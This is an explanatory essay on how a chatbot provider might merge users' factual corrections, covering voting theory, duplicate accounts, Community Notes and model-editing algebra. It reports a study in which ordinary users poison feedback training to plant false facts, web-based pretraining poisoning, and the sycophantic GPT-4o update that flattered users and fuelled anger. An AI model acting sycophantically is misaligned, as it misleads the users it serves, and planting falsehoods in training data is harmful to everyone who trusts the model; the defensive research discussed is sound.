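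I would not rely on this difficulty to prevent manipulation, because the results describe the worst case. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation*, by Conati, Niskanen and colleagues, gives algorithms for finding manipulations as well as proofs that finding them is hard. The proof for premise voting also concerns a user who wants the whole outcome to be as close as possible to her beliefs. The owners in our example needed only some addition to find their manipulation, and a small town's bridge has few enough linked facts for anyone to try every lie.

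Users may find it easier to change the merged answer by adding questions than by lying. In the earlier example, the answer changed once users' bases mentioned a toll exemption, a tax break and a plaque that depended on the listing. Any chatbot user can raise such topics, whereas a committee's chair controls what it considers.

### One person with several accounts

All these theorems assume a fixed set of participants, but on the internet a person can open extra accounts and cheat even while reporting her honest opinion. Suppose one of the two users who hold 100 opens two duplicate accounts that repeat her true beliefs. The sum rule's total for 111 rises from 8 to 12 while the total for 100 stays at 10, so 100 now has the lower total and wins. She gained by misreporting how many people agree with her. She still couldn't have gained by misdescribing the bridge, so Everaere and colleagues' guarantee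 for complete bases holds.

The median resists exaggeration well, but it is also vulnerable to duplicate accounts. One of the users who believe the answer is 1897 needs two duplicates to move the median from 1903 to 1897. Under premise voting, the user who holds 100 needs four duplicates to make most accounts reject q.

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody benefits from voting more than once. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) reviews which rules can meet this condition. A stronger version also rules out gains from casting several different votes. Bu showed in 2013 that any rule meeting the stronger version must treat voters alike and be strategy-proof, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. If voters may rank the options in any way, only a rule that ignores the votes meets the stronger version.

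Restricting what voters may want helps a little. Fioravanti and Massó (2024) studied one such setting, in which a group chooses any subset of a list of objects. They found that if a rule can produce every subset and is both false-name-proof and strategy-proof, it must require either one vote or everybody's vote for each object. Thresholds in between fail because one person can use duplicate identities to supply the extra votes, whether an object needs two or two hundred. Duplicates add nothing when one vote is enough to include an object, or when one vote against it is enough to block it.

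For corrections, this means the model would accept a statement as soon as one user requested it, or reject it as soon as one user objected. Neither rule is a sensible way to settle a fact such as a bridge's opening date. A provider that wants to count people therefore has to make extra accounts difficult or expensive to create, because the counting rule can't prevent one person from being counted several times.

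Duplicate corrections are less of a problem when the arbiter decides on evidence. Repeated text may still sway a language model in that role, as Schuster and colleagues found.

### False facts through the feedback button

Dishonest users can also influence a shared model through their ratings, and the provider may not realize that it is aggregating corrections. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT, 2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary account, who can only write prompts and rate the answers, could get a false fact into a model that the provider later trains on user feedback.

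The researchers ran the main experiments on Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open-weight model, and checked the results on another, Qwen 2.5-7B. The standard training set had 2,000 examples. The simulated attacker supplied 10% of them, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preference data. One target was a false claim about an invented animal. They measured how often the trained model picked the false claim when given a choice between it and a correct answer.

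| Who supplied the false material | Model picked the false claim |
|---|---|
| Nobody (before training) | 5% |
| An ordinary user, with two versions of the attack | 51% and 65% |
| Someone who could write training examples directly | 97% |

The last row is an upper bound and doesn't describe what a member of the public can do. The gap is wider when the model answers in its own words. Direct access to the data made the false claim appear in 93% of open-ended answers. For ordinary users, training sets of up to 5,000 examples had no such effect on claims about the invented animal or on false news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the rate reached 16%. These weaker results matter more for a correction to a shared model, because people mostly ask chatbots open questions.

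False financial news was easier to plant in the two-choice test. The model preferred the false headline 34% of the time before training and about 81% after. The rate was still 73% when 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. They suggest that ordinary feedback does little to cancel a consistent push in one direction because most of it is about other things.

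If that is right, obscure facts are the most vulnerable to corrections that users request but don't believe. Ratings about a famous bridge would include many from people who know when it was built, but ratings about a small bridge might all come from its owner. I am extrapolating, because the experiments didn't compare well-known and obscure subjects.

The model's general ability barely changed. On a short test of knowledge across many subjects, it scored 63.2% before training, 62.9% after training on directly written falsehoods, and around 60% after the attacks by ordinary users. A provider that checked only its usual benchmarks would not have noticed a problem.

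This evidence is limited. Most of the experiments used one training method, and the researchers report a much smaller effect with a second, 11% on two-choice questions and 5% on open ones. Both models are very small by current standards, and commercial providers may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't examine. Still, the study undermines the assumptions that ratings affect only a model's tone and that many honest users will outweigh a dishonest one.

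### What a provider can do about it

Identity checks directly target duplicate accounts. OpenAI already asks for proof of identity when someone wants personal data removed. Requiring it for every correction, however, would put off many people who had just noticed a wrong date, and the provider would have to store their documents. Checks also would not stop the two owners, who are real people with one account each.

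Limits per user are simpler, but it matters what they limit. Thirteen accounts sent over 40% of human suggestions to Grokipedia, and a cap on each user's total corrections would mainly restrict those contributors, who may be its most diligent. It seems better to let someone correct four thousand pages but count only one correction from them on each fact. Ratings could be limited in a similar way. If a provider used at most five ratings per account on any one subject, an attacker would need twenty accounts to supply the hundred poisoned examples that had a clear effect in the news experiment. This only helps if accounts are hard to get, so limits and identity checks are much more effective together.

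A reputation system gives more weight to users whose earlier corrections proved right. New accounts get almost no weight, which helps against duplicate accounts but also discounts a retired engineer who writes in once about a bridge she knows. A dishonest user can also build up a good record on easy facts, then use it to push a false correction he cares about. The system needs audits before it can start, because someone has to establish which earlier corrections were right.

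In an audit, the provider checks a sample of requests against documents. Of these defences, only an audit would catch the owners, because a dated photograph disproves their claim about p however many of them make it. Audits can also deter lying. Suppose a user gains G from a successful lie and loses L if caught, and the provider audits a share a of requests. She is better off lying if (1 − a)G > aL. If the provider audits one request in ten, L has to be more than nine times G for honesty to be better for her. For someone with a throwaway account, L is the trouble of opening another, so no realistic audit rate would deter her. For someone with a verified identity and years of accepted corrections, L could be large.

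Providers can also audit the training process. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) groups defences against poisoned data by when they act. Some remove suspicious examples before training, some reduce the influence of unreliable examples during it, and others use a small set of clean data afterwards to detect a poisoned model or correct its behaviour. Filters may struggle with plain facts, because an example with the date 1903 looks no more suspicious than one with 1897. After training, the provider could ask the new model open questions about the subjects that attracted the most feedback and compare its answers with the old model's. This comparison would reveal a changed date, but a general benchmark wouldn't.

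The analysis above does not cover people who avoid the provider's channels. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) finds that outsiders can get poisoned text into the web data used for a model's initial training, on a practical scale. It suggests that this may be easier in languages with less text online, where the same amount of false material makes up a larger share. An owner whose requests keep failing could publish a few web pages about her bridge in the hope that the next model will be trained on them.

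## Whether the combined answer is more likely to be true

Users who never lie can still agree on a wrong date. The best-known reason to trust a group more than its members is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a yes-or-no question with a true answer, such as whether the bridge opened before 1900. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two assumptions:

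- Competence: everyone has the same probability p of being right, and p is more than one half.
- Independence: whether one person is right has no bearing on how likely another is to be right.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. For n users it is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

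where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k users from n.

| Each user is right | Majority of 7 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 71% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 29% | 2% |

The same arithmetic applies in the second row, but there users are wrong more often than right, so adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

Duplicate accounts can cancel the benefit of a large group. If 30 duplicates that all vote for the falsehood join the 101 users who are right 60% of the time, a majority is 66 of 131 votes. A correct majority would have to come entirely from the real users, who cast about 61 correct votes on average. The probability that the majority is right falls from 98% to about 16%.

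### Why people who ask for corrections make a poor jury

Unlike jurors, who are summoned, users choose whether to send a correction. Suppose the model says a bridge opened before 1900, and 1,000 people who know something about the bridge read this. If 60% of them are right, 400 will disagree with the model if it is right and 600 if it is wrong. Only those who disagree write in, so the provider receives nothing but objections in either case. The useful evidence is the proportion of informed readers who object. If one objector in ten writes in, the provider receives 40 requests if the model is right and 60 if it is wrong, and has to judge which case it is in without knowing how many informed readers there were.

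Users also share sources. Suppose most people interested in old bridges read the same website. For three quarters of bridges, its page is clear and each reader is right 70% of the time. For the rest, the page is misleading and each reader is right 30% of the time. A user is still right 60% of the time overall, and a majority of seven is right 69% of the time, which is only slightly worse than before. But a majority of 101 is right only 75% of the time, and a million users would do no better, because a large majority is nearly always wrong when the page is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of the theorem for such cases, in which a very large group is only as reliable as the evidence its members share.

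The original theorem still doesn't apply when the clear and misleading pages are considered separately. Among readers of a misleading page, errors may be independent again, but each reader is right less than half the time. The entry calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, since the facts that must be held fixed to make people's errors independent include the ones that mislead them. Secret voting doesn't help either, because users who can't influence one another have still read the same page.

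Many people submit corrections because they have a stake in the answer, like the bridge's owners. Some evidence of this comes from Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrective notes on posts and rate one another's notes. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites research showing that contributors disproportionately flag and rate content they disagree with. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a note refuting a claim that an account called Shadow of Ezra made about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note earned a "helpful" rating in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The journal's researchers found at least twenty other such appeals by this channel and another.

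### How much weight a good source deserves

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that everyone is equally competent. If three archivists are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97% of the time. If four users who are each right 60% of the time join them, the majority of seven is right only 92% of the time. Accuracy falls even though the new users are right more often than not, because a simple count gives their votes the same weight as the archivists' votes.

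A weighted count avoids this loss. Suppose that 1897 and 1903 are the only candidates and are equally likely at first. If a source that is right with probability p reports 1897, the odds in favour of 1897 are multiplied by p/(1 − p). A second independent source multiplies them again by its own ratio. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the best weight for each source is

w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

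A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. One that is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41, so it takes about 5.4 of these to equal the first. An archive that is right 90% of the time should therefore outweigh five independent users who are each right 60% of the time, but not six, though both cases are close to a coin toss. A source that is right half the time gets no weight, and one that is right 40% of the time gets a negative weight, so its support for a date counts as evidence against that date.

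When all users are equally reliable, the probability that the majority is right depends only on its margin. If five users say that a bridge opened before 1900, two say it didn't, and each is right 60% of the time, the odds that the majority is right are 1.5³ to 1, or a probability of about 77%. The probability is the same for a vote of 52 to 49, because the margin is still three.

The formula also suggests a weight for the model's existing answer, which the merging postulates did not provide. If checks show that the model is right about 95% of comparable facts, its answer has a weight of 2.94, about the combined weight of seven users who are each right 60% of the time. This assumes that the model's training data and the users' sources are independent, but both may come from the same web page when the fact is about a small bridge.

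Mistaken estimates of reliability can seriously distort the combined answer. A provider that believes a 90% reliable source to be 99.9% reliable gives it the weight of 17 ordinary users. Copied claims cause a similar error. Five accounts that repeat one user's claim deserve a combined weight of 0.41, but a provider that treats them as independent gives them 2.03.

### Estimating reliability from the requests themselves

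A provider rarely knows how reliable its users are. Truth-discovery algorithms, developed for combining data from many websites, estimate reliability and truth together. A simple version works as follows:

1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each fact, accept the answer with the most weight behind it.
3. Score each source by how often it gave the accepted answers.
4. Turn the scores into weights and repeat from step 2 until the answers stop changing.

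Take three users who each send opening dates for the same ten bridges. Ana is right about all ten. Ben is wrong about bridges 1, 2 and 3, and Carla is wrong about bridges 3, 4, 5 and 6. On nine of the bridges at least two users agree on the true date, so it wins. On bridge 3 they send three different dates and a vote can't settle it. But on the other nine Ana agreed with the accepted date every time, Ben seven times and Carla six times. In the second round Ana therefore has the most weight, and her date for bridge 3 wins. The algorithm has found the best source without any outside check. (It needs a cap on the scores, because a perfect record would otherwise give Ana infinite weight.)

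Copying can make the same procedure fail. Suppose two careful users are right about all ten bridges, while three accounts copy their dates from a website that is right about only four. The three outvote the two wherever they disagree. After the first round, the copying accounts score 100% for agreement with the majority and the careful users score 40%. The second round gives the copying accounts more weight, so the algorithm settles on six false dates and rates the careful users as the least reliable.

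Shared mistakes can reveal copying. Independent users will often send the same true date, but they should rarely send the same unusual false one, so an algorithm can treat accounts with many errors in common as a single source. To identify those errors, it needs either some facts with known answers or enough independent sources to establish the answers. Relying on independent sources is circular, because the algorithm uses the errors to determine which sources are independent. The Conflict Resolution Tracer's trust scores avoid this problem because they depend on outside checks. The algorithm also needs several corrections from each account, so it can't assess the many users who send only one.

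### Right about the listing for the wrong reasons

When the facts are linked, a group can reach a true conclusion from false premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz's *Democracy and Argument* compares premise voting with conclusion voting on this point. Its example, a tenure candidate who must be good at both teaching and research, has the same structure as the bridge's listing rule.

In their model, each premise is true with probability q, independently of the other. Each voter judges each premise correctly with probability p and derives the conclusion from those two judgments. The table shows the results of their formulas for the bridge when q is 50%, p is 60%, and nobody has consulted the heritage register.

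| | 7 users: premise voting | 7 users: conclusion voting | 101 users: premise voting | 101 users: conclusion voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right about the listing | 75% | 77% | 98% | 75% |
| Right about the listing for the right reasons | 50% | 22% | 96% | under 1% |

With seven users, conclusion voting is slightly more likely to get the listing right, but much of this success is accidental. If the bridge is old and has lost its span, a user who believes it is not old and still has its span will correctly conclude that it isn't listed. Such accidents help only when the bridge isn't listed. If it is listed, users have to be right about both premises, so the second row also gives each method's chance of recognizing a listed bridge. A user who is right about each premise 60% of the time is right about both only 36% of the time. In a conclusion vote, a large majority will therefore almost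 certainly say that a listed bridge isn't listed.

Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that premise voting is always more likely to reach the right conclusion for the right reasons. If only the conclusion has to be right, conclusion voting can be more reliable when the group is small, its members are not very competent and the premises are rarely true. That advantage matters more to a tenure committee than to a chatbot, which also has to answer questions about the premises.

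### Which merging operator finds the truth

None of the nine postulates for merging directly concerns truth. In *The Epistemic View of Belief Merging*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis distinguish merging to represent the users' beliefs as well as possible from merging to find the true state of the world. For the second purpose, they add a postulate that the probability of the operator returning exactly the true outcome must approach 1 as more users join. The postulate applies when users are independent, have the same chances of error, and are each more likely to send a base that fits the true outcome than one that fits any particular false outcome.

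The operator that returns whichever outcome fits the most bases satisfies this postulate. The sum of Hamming distances and the ordered maximum do not, although the sum satisfies the other nine. In the bridge example, suppose the truth is 000, and that out of every hundred users about 40 send 000, 30 send 111 and 30 send 100. The truth is the most popular answer, but its total distance is about 120. The answer 100 has a smaller total, about 100, because it lies between the other two, so the sum selects it. Adding more users in these proportions makes this error more likely.

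Everaere and colleagues also simulated how many users the successful operator needs. They used seven true-or-false statements, which allow 128 outcomes, and each user's base fit the true outcome 90% of the time.

| How often each false outcome also fits a user's base | Users needed to find the truth more than 90% of the time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 40 |
| 80% | 230 |
| 85% | 800 |

Vague requests help little, even when they are correct. A user who says only that the bridge still has its original span rarely rules out the true answer, but also rules out few false ones.

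Whether the Hamming sum fails depends on the kind of mistakes users make. A later paper by Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, *Belief Merging Operators as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, treats each base as a noisy signal of the truth and examines which operator gives the best estimate. Under one model of the noise, a base is equally likely to fit each false outcome, and the best estimate is the outcome that fits the most bases. Under the other, an outcome that differs from the truth on d statements fits a user's base with probability pᵈ⁺¹, so small errors are more common than large ones. The best estimate is then the outcome with the smallest sum of Hamming distances to the bases.

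Counting near misses can make a large difference. If seven users each judge ten unrelated statements and get each one right 80% of the time, there is a 45% chance that nobody gets all ten right. When that happens, the operator that counts fitting bases can't return the truth, because nobody sent it. The Hamming sum, which here is the same as a majority vote on each statement, gets all ten right about 71% of the time overall.

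Neither operator is therefore better for every shared model. The Hamming sum suits errors such as misreading a digit or forgetting a repair. But users who describe a different bridge with the same name get several facts wrong at once, and may all send the same false combination. When the noise was low, Everaere and colleagues needed only about 30 bases to identify the truth among 1,024 outcomes under either model. However, their simulated users were independent, and real users seldom are.

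### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes tries to deal with one cause of shared error, political allegiance. A note appears publicly only if people who normally disagree both rate it as helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), most of them at Twitter, described the method, which researchers call bridging-based ranking. As Laprevotte explains, its core is a formula that predicts the rating that user u will give to note n:

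r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ.

Ratings are 0 for "not helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 1 for "helpful". The term μ is the average level, and iᵤ measures how generous the user is. fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the program calculates from the ratings. If the user and the note are on the same side, the product fᵤfₙ is positive and raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, iₙ, is the support for the note that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains.

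To appear, a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 and an fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must meet some other conditions. The program also penalizes large values of i five times as heavily as large values of f, so when support could come from either a shared viewpoint or real helpfulness, it tends to attribute the support to the viewpoint. The penalty also has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero. To reach 0.40, a note's k ratings must therefore exceed the predictions from the other terms by an average of at least 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k), which is 0.76 with ten ratings and 0.44 with a hundred.

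Published Community Notes seem to be accurate, at least on one subject. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system at X's parent company, cite a study that found 97% of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. That figure doesn't show how many accurate notes were never published. Laprevotte reports that about 9% of notes become public, on average 26 hours after the post. On 91% of posts for which someone proposed a note, readers never see one.

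A published note can disappear as more ratings come in. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later disappeared. The share of notes rated helpful also varies by language. In *Community Notes* (2025), it ranged from 5.83% in Polish to 24.26% in Serbian among languages with more than 1,000 notes. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had none rated helpful.

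Many notes fail because too few people rate them, rather than because they are poor. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, about a third of the notes that met every condition except the 0.40 threshold would have reached it if further ratings had resembled the earlier ones. But among those old enough to judge, 44.3% received no more ratings from qualified raters after the first day. Corrections to a rarely visited fact about a bridge would probably also get too few ratings.

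Since September 2025, approved AI programs have been able to write notes, while users still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues report that these programs have helped produce an 86% increase in the daily number of notes rated helpful, and that 42% of posts with a helpful note have only AI-written ones. A chatbot provider could similarly have a model draft a correction with its sources, then ask users from different camps to rate it.

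The method has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, two users with opposite politics may not be independent sources about a bridge. Both may have read the guidebook with the misprint, and the viewpoint scale can't detect that. Second, raters don't judge notes only on whether they are true. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined notes that flagged posts as misleading after users had asked whether those posts were true. Among the "not helpful" ratings, 54.3% gave as a reason that no note was needed, and only 29.4% said that the note was incorrect.

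Raters can also exploit the formula. According to *Gaming Consensus*, coordinated users could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings by faking agreement between opposing sides. A "not helpful" rating can also raise a note's score. X has since added countermeasures.

### When users prefer the worse model

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows the risk of treating users' approval as evidence of quality. Approval influenced both the model's training and OpenAI's decision to release it. The small number of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it, and the results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later said that "this was the wrong call". The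 model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

A larger trial would not have solved this. With more raters, the average rating measures more precisely how much people like the answers, but it still doesn't measure whether the answers are true. If most readers believe that a bridge opened in 1903, an answer of 1903 will win the comparison even if archival records date the opening to 1897. Condorcet's theorem applies only if each vote is a judgment about the fact and is more likely to be right than wrong, whereas a thumbs-up may only mean that the reader enjoyed the answer.

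OpenAI's account doesn't report whether the update got more facts wrong, so it is evidence only about approval and flattery. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and hold back a model over problems such as hallucination or deception, even if user trials looked good. These changes would reduce its reliance on approval.

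## Whether the model can carry out the decision

Suppose the provider has decided that the bridge opened in 1897, but the model still answers 1903. The provider can edit the model's weights or put the right date somewhere the model will read it. Weights are harder to check, because nobody can look up a single fact in them. Also, if the provider passes conflicting requests to a weight-editing program before deciding between them, the arithmetic of the edit will determine the model's answer, and nobody will be notified.

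### How an edit changes one layer

MEMIT, a 2023 editing method on which many later ones build, edits the layers that act as a lookup table. When the model reads a sentence about the bridge, each of these layers receives a vector k, the key, at the last word of the bridge's name. The key mainly represents the subject. The layer multiplies k by its weight matrix W, and later layers turn the output, Wk, into words. The output that would lead the model to answer 1897 is called the value, v, and represents the fact. The desired change in the output is therefore r = v − Wk.

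For a batch of requests, the editor puts the keys side by side in a matrix K and the wanted changes in a matrix R. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, it then adds to W the matrix

Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹.

C records which keys the model's existing knowledge uses. Developers estimate it from a large sample of text, such as 100,000 Wikipedia records, and multiply it by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly the edit protects old knowledge. Of all possible changes to W, this one gives the smallest total squared error over the old facts and the new ones together. It is a compromise, so even a single request moves the output only part of the way, by

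r · s/(1 + s), where s = kᵀC⁻¹k.

The number s measures how freely the key k can be edited. It is smaller when more existing facts depend on keys that point in a similar direction to k.

### Several requests for one key

Now suppose that m requests share the key k but want different changes, r₁ to rₘ. Every column of K is then the same, so R Kᵀ equals (r₁ + … + rₘ)kᵀ and K Kᵀ equals m·kkᵀ. A standard identity for inverting such matrices, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives (C + m·kkᵀ)⁻¹k = C⁻¹k/(1 + ms). The output therefore moves by

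Δk = (r₁ + … + rₘ) · s/(1 + ms).

This is the average requested change multiplied by ms/(1 + ms), which approaches 1 as ms grows. So with enough requests, or a key that is easy to edit, the output ends up close to the average of what everyone asked for.

Suppose five users ask for 1897 and two for 1903. The table shows how much of each wanted change goes into the output.

| s | One request alone | Change towards 1897 (5 users) | Change towards 1903 (2 users) |
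|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 29% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% | 25% |
| 10 | 91% | 70% | 28% |

The editor has in effect counted the requests, though nobody chose counting as the rule and no record shows the result. Unlike in a majority vote, the less popular date still affects the output. Later layers don't respond in strict proportion to that output, so a mixture of the two vectors could lead the model to answer 1897, 1903 or a date that nobody requested. If they did, the more popular date would probably come out ahead. There is no reason to expect the model to answer 1900, because the editor averages vectors rather than years.

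These conclusions come from the update formula, not from experiments. They assume a single layer and identical keys, but MEMIT spreads an edit over several layers, and different wordings of a request can produce slightly different keys. The same algebra applies to AlphaEdit, a more recent method that keeps edits away from the directions existing knowledge uses. In AlphaEdit's first round of edits, s is the squared length of the part of the key outside those directions, divided by a constant.

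Duplicate accounts add weight in this count, as they would in a vote. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the same edits 12 times, the remaining change the edits required shrank almost to nothing. A provider could look for this pattern to detect identical requests, but it would not show whether one person had sent them all.

The result also depends on when the requests arrive. If the two dates arrive in separate rounds and C stays fixed, the second edit closes s/(1 + s) of the remaining gap. For s = 10 that is 91%, so the output nearly matches the latest request. Zheng and colleagues recommend adding the keys of earlier edits to C to protect those edits from being forgotten. In their test on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the score for a set of old edits fell from 79.0 to 74.7 after 1,000 rounds of new edits with a fixed C, but only to 78.2 with an updated C. For two requests that share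 a key, updating C (with old and new keys weighted equally) moves the output by (r₁ + r₂)s/(1 + 2s), exactly as if both had arrived together. Updating C to reduce forgetting would therefore make the model average the two requests instead of favoring the latest one.

### Experiments with conflicting edits

Li, Zhang and colleagues built an early test of this kind, ConflictEdit, in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024). Its conflicts include reverse edits, which concern the same relation from either end, and composite edits, which conflict through a logical rule, as the requests for p, q and not-r do in the bridge example. They concluded that models can show conflicts when a question involves several consecutive edits.

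Zheng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about rival values. They had GPT-3.5 write a competing answer for each of 5,000 edits, then compared models given only the original edits with models given both sets.

| Original edits only → both sets | GPT-J | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Requested answer is the model's first choice | 92% → 49% | 58% → 24% |
| The same, for rephrased questions | 69% → 28% | 39% → 16% |
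| Requested answer is likelier than the model's old answer | 99% → 91% | 90% → 78% |

The last row shows that the conflicting edits still usually displaced the old answer but often failed to replace it with the requested one. With one request on each side, a rate of about half is consistent with averaging, but also with a model picking one of the two answers at random. The test scored only one side's answers, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

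In the first stage of their remedy, parties whose edits have failed report the problem, and the server keeps one of the conflicting requests according to a fixed rule, such as first come, first served. In the second stage, the winning party repeats its edit with related facts added to reinforce it. On 1,000 pairs of conflicting edits, this raised the share of cases in which the model gave the chosen answer from 37% to 77.6%. The server chooses only by order of arrival because, as they put it, "there is no objective standard to determine which edit should be retained". Facts about a bridge do have such a standard, though finding the answer may require a visit to the archive. The first stage would also be difficult for a public chatbot, since most users never check whether the model adopted their correction.

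Edits can interfere with each other even when the facts are compatible. In *MEMIT-Merge*, Dong, Shen and Xia (2025) assigned 100 invented facts to one person, John Smith, and the same facts to 100 different people. Each sentence began with the person's name, so all the facts about John Smith had the same key but needed different values.

| Successful edits in a batch of 100 | 100 subjects, MEMIT | One subject, MEMIT | One subject, MEMIT-Merge |
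|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 100% | 27% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 99% | 31% | 67% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 99% | 38% | 71% |

Success dropped sharply with even two edits about the same person. Edits worked better the further apart their keys were, and the keys differ somewhat when a sentence mentions the relation before the person, as in "The name of the father of John Smith is". Ordinary fine-tuning scored about the same on both sets of facts, which supports the researchers' view that the shared key causes the problem.

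This is a problem for a provider that has merged its users' requests into the coherent outcome 111, because carrying it out requires three edits about one bridge. If all three sentences begin with the bridge's name, each wanted change enters the output with a weight of less than a third. Although the provider chose statements that fit together, the editor would treat them much as it treats a dispute.

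MEMIT-Merge, the variant in the last column, searches for one value that makes all the facts about a subject as likely as possible together. Dong and colleagues designed it for compatible facts and didn't test it on rival dates. With rival dates, its objective would weight each date by the number of requests for it. Given five requests for 1897 and two for 1903, the best achievable result is a probability of 5/7 for 1897 and 2/7 for 1903. A model that always gave its most likely answer would then follow the majority, while one that picked answers at random according to their probabilities would give 1903 in about two conversations out of seven.

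### Old answers that return

Once the provider has chosen between conflicting answers, it has to remove the rejected one from the model. Several recent methods try to do this, though they were designed for outdated facts rather than disputes between users.

*CoME* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2025) removes the old fact while writing the new one. It computes the change that would make the model give the old answer, then sets aside the part shared with the new edit, which seems to carry general language ability. It subtracts a tenth of the remainder, and only where the remainder is largest. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the combined score for accuracy, rephrased questions and unrelated facts rose from 85.8 with plain MEMIT to 86.4. The score for rephrased questions rose more, from 88.6 to 91.1, but the model kept slightly less of its unrelated knowledge. On Llama 3, the combined score stayed at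 78.2.

A method from February 2026, CoRSA, has larger effects. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, measure an edit by its margin, the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one. They show that an edit with margin γ survives a later weight change Δ if

γ > −g·Δ + (κ/2)‖Δ‖²,

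where g is the slope of the margin and κ limits how sharply it curves. CoRSA therefore trains a small add-on module in two ways at once. It teaches the model to prefer the new answer to the old one, which raises γ, and it looks for settings at which small changes to the weights make little difference, which lowers κ.

| | Standard LoRA training | MEMIT | CoRSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer to rephrased questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 47% | 66% |
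| New answer to rephrased questions, Qwen-3-4B | 25% | 27% | 40% |
| Old answer to rephrased questions, Qwen-3-4B | 9.8% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Old answer returns after later edits, Qwen-3-4B | 17.1% | 12.7% | 7.7% |

All the methods succeeded 97% to 98% of the time on the exact wording used for the edit. A provider that checked its correction by repeating the user's question would see almost no failures, even though the smaller model gave the new answer to fewer than half of the rephrased questions.

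CoRSA also requires the provider to specify which answer to reject. A provider that has already decided against 1903 can do this. If it instead passed on every user's preference, five for 1897 over 1903 and two for 1903 over 1897, the preference part of the training would again tend towards a balance set by the number of users on each side.

### Combining edits from several parties

When several parties have edited their own copies of the model, a server can't simply average the copies, because each edit then loses most of its strength. In CollabEdit, Zheng and colleagues use the editing formula to correct for this. If party i computes the change Δᵢ from keys Kᵢ, the server adds up

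Δᵢ (C + KᵢKᵢᵀ)(C + Σⱼ KⱼKⱼᵀ)⁻¹

over all the parties. The first bracket cancels the division that party i made using only its own keys, and the second divides by the keys of all the parties together. The result equals the change that one editor holding every request would have made. With ten copies of GPT2-XL and 500 edits to each, CollabEdit scored 77.2, against 77.1 for editing all 5,000 facts in one place and 39.2 for a simple average.

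To keep their requests private, the parties send KᵢKᵢᵀ instead of the keys. Zheng and colleagues show that many sets of keys produce the same matrix when a party has at least two keys. A user with a single correction has only one key, and the matrix reveals it except for its sign. Sugawara and Okada also warn that keeping requests local guarantees little privacy when a party has few edits. The design therefore suits a hospital with hundreds of corrections much better than a person with one.

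They also found that CollabEdit's merge depends on the editor. It cancels MEMIT's division exactly but not AlphaEdit's, which has a different form. These results come from splitting 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL among ten parties.

| | Successful edits | Neighbouring facts left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, all edits in one place | 97.1% | 64.4% |
| AlphaEdit with CollabEdit's merge | 79.7% | 60.2% |
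| AlphaEdit with a simple average | 31.2% | 77.2% |
| FedAlphaEdit | 94.7% | 66.4% |

The simple average looks best in the last column only because it changed the model so little. With CollabEdit's merge, the success rate fell as more parties took part, from 93.8% with two to 87.3% with five and 79.7% with ten. FedAlphaEdit prevents most of this loss by having the parties send statistics that match AlphaEdit's division.

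Sugawara and Okada prove that their merge exactly reproduces central editing if each party computes its edits in one step, all protect the same existing knowledge, and all calculate their keys from the same state of the model. Records of earlier edits must also add up to what a central editor would have. Editing several layers breaks the condition about the state of the model, because changing a lower layer alters the keys that reach the higher ones. The researchers attribute the remaining gap of 2.4 points to this. When they edited only one layer, the success rate came within 0.1 points of central editing.

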